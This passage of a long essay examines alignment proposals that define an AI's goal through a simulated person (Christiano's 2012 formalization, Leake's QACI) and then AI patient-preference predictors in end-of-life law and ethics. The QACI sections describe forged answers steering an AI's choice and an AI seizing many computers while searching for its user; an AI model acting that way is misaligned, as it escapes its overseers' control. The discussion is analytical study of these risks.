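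The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the idea more precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). His proposal takes a mathematical model of one person's brain, places it in an imagined environment with an unlimited computer, and defines the AI's goal by whatever the simulated person eventually outputs. The AI doesn't have to run the simulation, but it would have to estimate the result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to defining a number as the count of primes below some enormous limit, which is easy to state even if nobody can do the counting. Christiano did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI, but he called his proposal the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

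*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that this leaves the hard work to simulated people instead of explaining how to do it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that the designers still have to choose whose brain to model, from what period of life, and how long to run the simulation. Even deciding whether to simulate hunger involves a moral choice. Hungry people may reason badly and be less generous, but someone who could never feel hunger might understand suffering less well. Ruth's daughter faces similar choices on a smaller scale.

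### How QACI works

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI (pronounced "quashy"), keeps the simulated adviser but identifies her by a period in a real person's past. It works like this:

1. Before the AI starts pursuing any goal, a computer generates a huge file of random data, called the question, and shows it to a user who knows the plan.
2. The user thinks for a day, for example, and then stores a reply, called the answer.
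3. The AI starts up and locates both files in its model of the past.
4. It considers what would have happened if the question file had contained something else, such as a request to define a good goal.
5. It works out or estimates what the user would then have stored as her answer.
6. It interprets that answer as mathematics, which either defines the goal or asks for another round.

The random data identify the user and the day, because a file that long is very unlikely to occur anywhere else by chance. The data contain nothing about her values, but once the AI has identified her and the day, it can use any method to learn about her.

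Suppose the user is an engineer called Nadia, who received her random file on a Monday morning. The AI considers the same Monday, but with a file that contains a request to score two plans: waiting for people to review the AI's designs, and starting to build at once. The imagined Nadia can't finish in one day, so she writes notes and asks for another round. The AI then considers the same Monday with those notes in the file. On the third round she returns a formula that scores waiting at 0.80 and building at 0.75.

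Nadia starts each round with the values she had that morning and knows nothing of the earlier rounds except what the notes contain. Her values therefore drift less than they would over a thousand years of continuous thought. They could still drift, since each set of notes could push the next Nadia a little further in the same direction.

The AI can't be certain where the files are or how the world works, so it has to combine many hypotheses. In the formal version by Leake and Persson, the answers score the AI's possible actions. Simplified, with the scores averaged, the formula is:

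Score(a) = Σₕ w(h) × uₕ(a)

Here *a* is an action, and *h* is a hypothesis about the laws of physics and the location of the files. The weight *w(h)* is larger for simpler hypotheses, and the weights add up to 1. The term *uₕ(a)* is the score, from 0 to 1, that the user's answer gives the action if hypothesis *h* is true. The AI looks for the action with the highest total. Leake and Persson leave open whether averaging is the best way to combine the scores.

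### Finding the right Nadia

The AI locates the question by considering pairs of programs. The first program splits a complete description of the world into the file and everything else. The second combines everything else with a different file of the same length to rebuild the world. Leake and Persson favour pairs that are simple and quick to run, and require the first program to recover whatever file the second one inserts.

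Many odd programs might still pass. *A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, an earlier version of the mathematics, warns that a pair might work for the real question but return nonsense for imagined ones. With enough such pairs, the nonsense could outweigh the user's answers.

Fakes are a worse problem than rubbish. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already considered how a mathematical description of a person could go wrong if a far more powerful agent were simulating that person. In QACI, an intelligence elsewhere in the universe, or in the future, might make copies of the question file and attach answers of its own. Suppose the AI gives 90% of the weight to the real Nadia and 10% to a fake that wants building to start:

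| Action | Real Nadia's score | Fake's score | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for review | 0.80 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Start building | 0.75 | 1 | 0.775 |

The AI chooses the option the fake prefers, even though it is fairly confident that it has found the right person. In this example, any weight above about 5% would be enough for the fake to determine the choice. A fake has the most influence when the real user thinks the options are nearly equal.

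Leake and Persson use several defences against forged answers. They favour matches close to the expected time, and require the question to fall in time between two other large records. Each imagined answer must also begin with a long code calculated from the answer and its question. Calculating the code takes a lot of computation, which should count against hypotheses in which the locating programs make up an answer. A forger with enough computing power could presumably calculate it too, though. These measures make forgery harder, but they don't show that the remaining fakes would have too little weight to matter.

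The risk of failure also grows with the number of rounds. An imagined Nadia might have an accident before she replies, or spill coffee on her keyboard and send nonsense that the AI reads as mathematics. If each round has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a chain of a million rounds has about a 63% chance of at least one failure. Leake proposes asking a thousand Nadias slightly different versions of each question and filtering out garbled replies. This should work well against accidents such as spilled coffee, but it would not help much if Nadia found a bad argument convincing, because every copy would probably fall for it.

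### What the imagined user would notice

QACI avoids part of the dispute over which possible world a counterfactual describes by stipulating that we change the file, keep everything else the same and see what follows. One critic objected that the imagined situations become stranger as the rounds go on, so a flawed definition of counterfactuals would produce strange results. Leake replied that the definition might be wrong but would not leave the counterfactual undefined.

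That is a fair reply to the charge of vagueness, but a precise definition can still describe the wrong situation. A random file would almost never contain a clear question about an AI's goals. Since Nadia knows the plan, she can be almost certain when she opens such a file that she is the imagined Nadia and that the real one saw gibberish. Like the judge's briefly conscious Brother Fox, she is in a situation that the person she speaks for never faced.

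If the simulated person realizes she is simulated, her answer could change. In the discussion of *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, his summary of the 2012 proposal, Christiano said his views about the moral importance of hypothetical people would change if he found himself in a clearly hypothetical situation. Another participant worried that if people's values are largely selfish, the simulated people might tell the AI to look after them instead of the living.

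The discussion also identified a loophole in the main argument for consulting the past. If the simulated person tries to predict what the AI will do with each possible answer and chooses her answer accordingly, then how the AI would behave influences what she says, even though it can't affect the past. She might, for example, pick a goal that is easy to achieve. One suggested safeguard was to keep her from taking the AI's behaviour into account, at least until she knew how to do so safely.

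### The living user's objections

Suppose the AI finds the right Nadia and predicts her perfectly. The real Nadia is now five years older, has learned a lot and thinks the goal is a mistake. The simplest version of QACI is designed to give her objection no authority, because the AI might have talked her into it.

Doctors would have to accept a capable patient's change of mind, and Yudkowsky accepted a similar rule between friends: if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He thought different precautions applied to an AI, and he may be right. But an AI that ignores every later change of mind to protect Nadia from manipulation will also ignore changes based on what she learned without being manipulated.

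A defender can answer that the earlier Nadia could choose any goal, including having the AI listen to her later self. The living Nadia would then have a say, with her earlier self's actual or predicted approval. But the original difficulty would return, because the earlier Nadia would have to specify which of her later opinions to trust and which to treat as products of the AI's influence. Neither Nadia has an obvious right, either, to choose goals for everyone else the system would affect.

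### Whether any system would pursue the goal

QACI describes what an AI should aim at. Orthogonal, the organisation set up to develop QACI, treats building an AI that pursues a formal goal as a separate task. Developers currently shape AI systems mainly through training, and have no known way to ensure that a system will pursue an arbitrary mathematical goal they give it.

A computer also cannot calculate the QACI formula exactly. *A rough sketch* calls it "highly uncomputable" and expresses the hope that a powerful AI could approximate it, since even a human can make some helpful guesses about what the user would want. For example, an AI might reasonably guess that Nadia would not want it to destroy the planet while it worked out the details of what she would want.

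Critics of Christiano's proposal doubted that an AI would get this far in time. One critic imagined replacing the brain data in the goal's definition with a scrambled code that still identified the data uniquely. The AI could not work out from the code alone that torture was bad. Christiano had suggested that it could learn from people or ask them, but the critic wanted to know what it would ask, since nobody knows how to define "torture" mathematically. The objection is also fairly strong against QACI, whose random file contains no information about the user's values. Until the AI has found and understood Nadia, it has little reason to be careful, and it might take over many computers to look for her.

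The most serious practical objection is that if engineers could make an AI behave safely while it was still unsure of its goal, they would already have solved much of the problem QACI is supposed to solve. QACI might still help them decide what the AI should do next.

Orthogonal's plans have not yet led to a public demonstration. LessWrong's *Organization Updates* dates the organisation's launch to April 2023, when it called QACI its foremost project and expected significant progress within "months to years". *The QACI alignment plan* lists the resulting posts, which cover the mathematics, the problem of locating the files and the philosophy behind the scheme. It is unclear whether anyone is still actively developing QACI. A comment in *Human minds are fragile* describes the older idea of a simulated person in a box as mostly superseded.

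### When a model might be someone

In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky worries that an AI could create new people by modeling existing ones accurately. To predict the planets well, astronomers had to stop fitting patterns and track a simplified version of each planet from moment to moment. Similarly, the most accurate model of a woman, one that predicts even what she says about her own experiences, may work so much like her that it is also a person, though not necessarily the same one. An AI that tried millions of such models and discarded the inaccurate ones might be killing millions of people.

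The model might have averages and gaps where a real mind has definite thoughts. Yudkowsky says it would be very convenient if this kept the model from being conscious, but nobody knows that it would.

Yudkowsky proposes looking for a test, which he calls a nonperson predicate, that must output 1 for every person and may output either 0 or 1 for anything else. A 0 therefore guarantees that a program is not a person, but a 1 doesn't establish that it is one. The test doesn't require a complete theory of consciousness, but it must output 0 for some useful programs. A test that always output 1 would never classify a person as a nonperson, but it wouldn't permit any program to run. Yudkowsky had no useful test to offer.

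A commenter asked why the AI couldn't solve this problem for us. Yudkowsky replied that it would have to learn how consciousness works without simulating anything conscious in the process. QACI faces the same difficulty. Nadia might say that the AI should treat simulated people well, but the AI may have to simulate her in detail to find that out. It could make a rough guess instead, as her friends would, and probably harm nobody. But if that guess isn't accurate enough, the detail needed to improve it may also make the AI's model of her a person.

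### Creating someone to ask her a question

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) examine the ethics of whole-brain emulation, copying a brain's causal structure in a computer. They imagine Emma, an emulation based on scans of thousands of volunteers. To make her safe and useful, a company deceives her, rewrites her goals, deletes many copies of her and sells her labour. Bradley and Saad list ten ways this plausibly wrongs her.

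A simulated Nadia who spends one day answering a question would escape some of these problems. Nobody would rewrite her values, since that would spoil the answer. But her makers would still create her for their own purposes, confine her and then end her existence. Keeping a backup might avoid killing her, but someone would have to decide what to do with all the backups. A pleasant simulated day wouldn't necessarily make up for this treatment either. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's point that you can't justify punching a colleague by saying you once supported her pay rise.

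Creating a simulated person doesn't give her makers the right to end her life, even if she would never have existed otherwise and her end is painless. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that parents could use the same excuse to kill their children. It is harder to say whether creating someone for a single good day is wrong, and the answer may depend on whether she wants another day.

The problem remains even if we are unsure whether emulations are conscious. Bradley and Saad think that, on present evidence, it would be unreasonable to assign a probability below 1% to an emulation like Emma having interests comparable to a human being's. At a probability of 1%, running a million one-day rounds of QACI as full emulations would carry a 1% chance of creating and ending a million people, a risk few would accept for a slightly better answer.

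Those figures are about emulated brains, which are very different from a language model given Ruth's emails. Bradley and Saad argue that some advanced successors of today's models may also merit moral consideration. If so, the concern would apply whether or not the model was imitating Ruth.

### Another person's agreement

Suppose that a future hospital could emulate Ruth as she was the day before her stroke, and that the emulation was a person. If the emulation said yes to the ventilator, that might be excellent evidence of what Ruth would have said. But on most views of personal identity, the emulation would be a different person from the patient, and could no more waive the patient's rights than an identical twin could.

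The emulation would also have rights of her own. Ruth might have signed a form at 69 agreeing to the emulation and its deletion, and the emulation might remember signing it. But if the emulation now asked the staff not to switch her off, the form wouldn't settle the matter, because she would be a capable person refusing something about to happen to her.

Bradley and Saad doubt that an emulation's makers can solve this by getting her agreement. Nobody can ask her before she exists. If the makers shaped her to agree, her agreement counts for little, and if they deceived her, it isn't informed.

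The staff would be tempted to deceive the emulated Ruth because the truth could distort her answer. If they told her what she was, she might think about her own survival, drag out the conversation, or feel a sympathy for the woman in the bed that Ruth never had occasion to feel. If they let her believe that she was Ruth, talking to a doctor on an ordinary afternoon, she would probably answer more as Ruth would have, but they would be lying to her about her entire situation to learn what somebody else wanted. Ruth's daughter would do better with a cruder model that clearly wasn't a person, even if it was right a little less often.

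## Giving the simulated answer weight in a real decision

Suppose Ruth's daughter consults a model of this cruder kind, and it estimates a 75% chance that her mother would want to continue treatment. What she should do with that estimate depends partly on where the hospital is, because laws differ on how far a patient's likely choice should determine her treatment and on what evidence is needed to prove that choice.

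### What the law requires

The modern American cases begin with the New Jersey Supreme Court's *In Re Quinlan* (1976), about a 22-year-old woman in a coma whose father wanted to take her off a respirator. According to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, the court held that a patient keeps her right to control her treatment after she loses capacity, and that her representative should use their "best judgment" about what she would want if she were miraculously competent. The Center for Practical Bioethics' *Case Study* reports that the court let doctors withdraw life support without civil or criminal liability if they saw no reasonable possibility of recovery and a hospital ethics committee agreed.

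The judges gave little weight to what Quinlan had told friends about being kept alive by machines, because they thought the remarks too remote and impersonal. In the 1985 case of Claire Conroy, a nursing home resident, the same court said it had been wrong to disregard them. A model trained on emails would rely heavily on such remarks.

The closest thing to a ruling on population predictors may be a 1977 Massachusetts case. Joseph Saikewicz was 67, had leukaemia and had never had capacity. Most people with his illness chose chemotherapy. The state's highest court accepted that other patients' choices have some value as indirect evidence, but held that the main test was what Saikewicz himself would want, given that he would never understand why the treatment was hurting him. It upheld the decision to withhold chemotherapy.

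In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990), the parents of Nancy Cruzan, who had severe brain damage after a car crash, wanted to stop her artificial feeding. Missouri's highest court had refused because it found no clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted this. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a state may require such evidence but does not have to. It reasoned that a standard of proof partly reflects a society's judgment about who should bear the risk of a mistake. It also held that Missouri could choose to defer only to the patient's own wishes rather than leave the decision to her family.

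English law requires decisions to be made in the patient's best interests, which it defines partly by the patient's own outlook. Under section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, the decision-maker must consider, as far as they can reasonably find out, the patient's past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything relevant the patient wrote while capable. They must also consider the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced the patient's decision. In *Aintree v James* (2013), about a man in intensive care whose family and doctors disagreed over further treatment, Lady Hale said the purpose of the test is to consider matters from the patient's point of view. She rejected the idea that his wishes meant whatever a reasonable patient would think, but also held that his wishes need not prevail.

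German law is closer to substituted judgment. Under section 1827 of the Civil Code, if the patient left no directive that fits her situation, her representative must work out her treatment wishes or her "presumed will". The representative has to rely on concrete indications, such as her earlier statements, her ethical or religious convictions and her other personal values.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the best-interests standard for adults. Its first General Comment (2014) holds that if nobody can determine a person's will and preferences after significant efforts, others should act on the "best interpretation" of them. The comment is influential but not binding. It also doesn't settle the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser, since a patient who refused treatment in advance but is now content has expressed preferences on both sides.

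### Whether a court would look at the output

These legal texts neither mention predictive models nor rule them out. An English judge could probably consider one, because the Court of Protection, which hears such cases, has wide discretion over evidence. But a model that falls back on common opinion would describe something close to the "reasonable patient", a standard Lady Hale rejected.

In Germany, a prediction from population data would probably fail on its own, because it contains no concrete indication of what this patient wanted. A dated email from Ruth would qualify, whether a model or her daughter found it. In a state with Missouri's standard, a lawyer seeking to stop treatment would struggle to persuade a judge with a model that is right about 70% of the time. A much more confident prediction might do better if the model was well calibrated, though the judge might still want evidence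 about the particular patient, as in the case of the blue bus. A rule drafted for US federal courts in 2025 would hold machine-generated evidence to the reliability standards for expert witnesses, but state courts hear most cases like Ruth's.

A simulated person has already appeared in a courtroom. *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) describes a Harvard panel that included Stacey Wales, whose family used AI to create an impact statement depicting her late brother. That statement is a poor precedent for Ruth, because an impact statement is meant to show a judge how a crime has harmed people, not to prove what a dead or unconscious man would have chosen.

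For now, the records behind a prediction are likely to carry more legal weight than the prediction itself, which is another reason to prefer a model that cites its sources.

### Permission to build the model

Whoever uses those records also needs the right to do so. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* proposes that people should ideally give permission in advance and choose which kinds of data a model may use. A person might allow her medical records but not her social media posts. Ahmad wants people to be able to review, update or withdraw their data from time to time, since someone who agreed at 60 may change their mind by 68.

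If the patient never gave permission, *The Enduring Promise* suggests asking her surrogate or using only public material such as blog posts. Public posts raise fewer privacy problems, but they are also the most likely to show a polished version of the person.

A surrogate's permission is weaker for reading private messages than for making medical decisions. Ruth's daughter has authority over the ventilator because somebody has to make that decision, but nobody has to read Ruth's messages. If Ruth had hidden a love affair from her daughter, the daughter would be agreeing on Ruth's behalf to let herself find out. *The Enduring Promise* points out that a hospital can run a model on its own computers, which keeps the data from outside companies but doesn't keep Ruth's secrets from her family. The people who wrote to Ruth haven't agreed to have their messages read either.

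UW Bothell's *Creating digital familial bonds after life* describes "Grandpabot", a simulation Ahmad built of his late father so that his children could get to know their grandfather. He used his father's letters and recordings of their conversations, which he had not made with a bot in mind. Ahmad remembers a very relaxed man, but his older siblings remember a strict one, and he acknowledges that the model reflects the father he knew. A model of Ruth built from what her daughter happened to keep would have the same slant. This could matter far more in a decision about Ruth's intensive care than it does in introducing children to their grandfather.

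Some people would not want an algorithm consulted at all, and Mainz's objection to predictors is based on this kind of preference. If Ruth had told her doctor that she didn't want one used, that should settle the matter, even if the model was more accurate than her daughter. If she never mentioned it, the obvious ways of finding out are circular. Her daughter could ask the model whether Ruth would have minded, but that would require building the model Ruth might have objected to. Or her daughter could rely on what most people think. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which a majority of patients supported using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. But that uses population data to justify using population data, which an objector might dislike.

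Without any sign that Ruth objected, it seems reasonable to consult a population predictor, since it needs only a few facts the hospital already has. Opening thirteen years of private messages needs a stronger justification. Ruth's daughter could start with the two records she already knows about and look further only if they leave the decision in real doubt.

### What job to give the output

Most proponents want the output to be one piece of evidence among several. This is the least demanding use, because a model no more accurate than Ruth's daughter can still help if it makes different mistakes. The main danger is counting the same evidence twice. If the same email leads both the daughter and the model towards stopping, their agreement adds very little.

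Using the model as a tie-breaker would let it decide the whole outcome whenever people who know the patient well disagree, even though the role sounds just as modest. If Ruth had two children who disagreed, for example, the hospital might let the model decide between them. *The Enduring Promise* quotes Nikola Biller-Andorno and colleagues, who argue that a predictor used to question surrogates or resolve their disputes should demonstrably outperform them. Its average accuracy over easy and hard cases together would not show that.

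Patients with no relatives or friends to speak for them have the greatest need for a prediction. *The Enduring Promise* says it is hard to imagine a better way to approximate what these patients wanted, though it accepts that they are especially vulnerable and need institutional safeguards. A prediction could at least prompt staff to think about the patient's own outlook. It shouldn't settle the decision automatically, because nobody who knew the patient would be there to notice an absurd answer. English law already requires hospitals to appoint an independent advocate for such patients when they face serious treatment decisions, and the advocate could question the prediction and look for what it missed.

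Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, suggest using predictors to support decisions about best interests. They argue that predictors could make these decisions more accurate, consistent and quick, even if we accept the objection that predictions rely too much on impersonal information. They call this use a "safe harbour" in which developers could resolve the technical questions about predictors. The idea has merit, because what similar patients want is a sensible starting point for judging what would be good for Ruth, and in England her likely wishes are roughly part of that judgement anyway. But calling the prediction an input to best interests does not stop it from dominating the decision. A tired doctor with a percentage on the screen may still pay too little attention to Ruth's comfort or her daughter's doubts.

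Drafting a directive is different because the person can still correct the draft. If Ruth had read one at 69, changed it and signed it, her doctors would have her own decision to follow. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* argues that a patient's deliberate statement of her will respects her autonomy better than even a highly accurate prediction, and calls for more investment in digital tools that help people make such statements. Sim and colleagues tested their agent on people who could still dispute its answers, which is the right setting for drafting directives.

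People disagree about how much advance care planning helps. Starke and Jox prefer it to digital twins and say that it has "amply proven its effectiveness". *The Enduring Promise* cites a review by Sean Morrison and colleagues that found no evidence that such planning influences end-of-life decisions or makes patients more likely to get care that fits their goals. Starke and Jox have in mind comprehensive programmes that involve the family, so both could be right about different kinds of planning. Even so, the dispute weakens the case for spending on directives alone. Better planning also can't help Ruth, who can no longer sign a directive, and in her case the simulated answer can only count as evidence.

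### How sure the daughter needs to be

It may seem obvious that 75% is enough to continue and that 40% would not be. This assumes that the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Suppose instead that wrongly withholding treatment is three times as bad as wrongly giving it. Let *p* be the chance that Ruth would want treatment, and count a wrongful continuation as one unit of harm:

- expected harm of continuing = (1 − *p*) × 1
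- expected harm of stopping = *p* × 3

Continuing is better when 1 − *p* is less than 3*p*, which means when *p* is above 1/4. More generally, if wrongly stopping is *k* times as bad as wrongly continuing, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + *k*).

With a threshold of 1/4, the doctors should stop only if they are more than 75% sure that Ruth would refuse. This quantifies the reasoning in *Cruzan*, where the judges let Missouri place more of the risk of error on the people who wanted to stop treatment.

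Ruth, at 75%, is far above that threshold. In the invented figures used earlier, her email halved the odds that she would want to continue. The email would have to divide those odds by more than 18 to bring the probability below 25%, so her daughter doesn't need to work out exactly how much it should count.

That changes if the harms are weighed differently. Someone who dreads years without speech more than death may think that wrongly continuing is the worse mistake:

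| Wrongly stopping, compared with wrongly continuing | Continue if the chance is above | Email alone (67%) | Both records (75%) | Treatment at 69 alone (86%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as bad | 25% | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Equally bad | 50% | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| A third as bad | 75% | Stop | Exact tie | Continue |
| A quarter as bad | 80% | Stop | Stop | Continue |

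In the bottom two rows, the decision depends on which records the model used and how heavily it weighted them. Two people building the model honestly could make different choices and reach opposite conclusions about Ruth's life.

The ratio therefore needs at least as much attention as the probability, and Ruth's own view of the two mistakes should help set it. Otherwise the doctors would predict what she wanted but apply somebody else's values when they decide. Her daughter could ask the model which mistake Ruth would have minded more, or consider how Ruth talked about other people's deaths. If nothing in Ruth's life indicates the answer, the cautious choice is to keep her alive for the time being.

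The harms also change over time. Six more weeks on a ventilator would harm Ruth much less than six more years, and her doctors will know more about her speech by then, so a high ratio makes sense at first. But if Ruth recovers enough to breathe unaided and never speaks, there will be no ventilator to switch off, and she could spend years in the condition she dreaded. Before agreeing to wait, the daughter should ask the doctors when Ruth might start breathing unaided.

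Developers should apply the ratio only once. Ahmad's proposal to penalise wrong predictions of refusal more heavily would already build the ratio into the model. If a developer gave three times the weight to mistakes about people who wanted treatment, the model would tend to triple its estimate of the odds that a patient wanted treatment. An output of 25% would then mean a true chance of about 10%, and doctors who also used the 1/4 threshold would be much more cautious about withholding treatment than they intended.

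### What surrogates say they want

Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 Americans who had made at least one medical decision for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years. The interviewer described a population predictor that did not yet exist and asked what they thought of it. Twenty-one supported using it if it made surrogates more accurate.

Several surrogates liked the idea of a predictor as a starting point. One compared it to having a road map instead of a scratch piece of paper. A woman who had decided for her husband of more than 60 years thought it might reassure people that they were "not alone in this mess". Others felt it would suit people who knew the patient less well than they did. The interviewers point out that relatives who have known a patient for decades are often wrong, so those who feel they need a predictor least may still benefit from one. But confidence also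 seems to protect surrogates from distress, and a prediction that contradicts them could undermine that confidence.

Nearly all of them (24) thought the surrogate should decide whether and how to use the predictor. Five worried that hospitals might use it to deny expensive care. Leaving the decision to the surrogate conflicts with what patients tend to say. Howard and colleagues cite earlier research in which most patients preferred the method that best predicted their wishes, even over one that was easier on their families. They suggest that people discuss this with their surrogates in advance and consider choosing a different surrogate if they can't agree.

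The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through clinicians at four urban hospitals. Participants were not reacting to a real prediction about a real relative, and the researchers did not ask them about a model that had read the patient's emails.

Howard and colleagues also suggest a compromise they call a "soft" default, in which the doctor proposes the predicted treatment and goes ahead unless the surrogate objects. This would spare an uncertain daughter from having to choose alone. However, a default on a form can influence people's decisions about their own deaths, so a default proposed by a doctor can probably influence a daughter's decision about her mother's. A frightened relative who says nothing has also not necessarily agreed. Continuing treatment for now is a fairly safe default because the daughter can still object later, but doctors should not stop treatment based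 only on a prediction and a relative's silence.

### Who ends up deciding

Starke and Jox worry that surrogates, professionals and even patients will want to hand their judgment over to a machine. The temptation is understandable, since Howard and colleagues cite research in which a third of surrogates for intensive care patients developed symptoms associated with post-traumatic stress, rising to nearly 82% among those who had made end-of-life decisions. Starke and Jox think a model can never take responsibility for such a decision, so if everyone defers to it, nobody has taken responsibility.

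The law could add to the pressure. Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) note in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* that American courts have put substituted judgment ahead of best interests. A hospital team might therefore feel bound by a model presented as delivering substituted judgment in its purest form. In the paper's example, Ms. P has spent almost a week on a ventilator and her kidneys are now failing. Her family doubts that dialysis would help her, but the algorithm favours it on the basis of old Facebook posts, in which she tended to look happier than she was. The family may have watched her quality of life decline since then, yet find it hard to dispute the algorithm's numerical result.

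*The Enduring Promise* replies that using the P4 should be optional, unless the patient is known to have wanted it, and that hospital policy should keep people responsible for the decision. Disagreeing with the model might even help relatives, by prompting them to ask whether they are following the patient's values or their own needs. One of the paper's reviewers warned that even a voluntary tool might make surrogates feel obliged to use it. The paper acknowledges this risk and proposes small, controlled trials that measure the pressure to defer. Trials are the right test, because a policy that leaves the daughter in charge doesn't show whether she will defer to the model in practice.

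Some precautions take little effort. Ruth's daughter could write down her view and her reasons before she sees the prediction, so that she and the doctors can tell afterwards whether it changed her mind and why. Ahmad wants staff to record how they accepted, modified or rejected each output, and wants disputed ones to go to an ethics review. He also gives reasons not to give such systems a human persona, since a warm tone could manipulate a family. A prediction worded the way Ruth spoke would be very hard for her daughter to refuse, so the model should answer in the plainest language it can.

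Ahmad is a research fellow at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, where he studies how AI might be used near the end of life. In his October 2025 paper, he wrote that no AI surrogate was in clinical use because of ethical and technical limitations. He says hospitals should not use them if the evidence shows they are unsafe or incompatible with human dignity, and he doesn't treat their arrival as inevitable.
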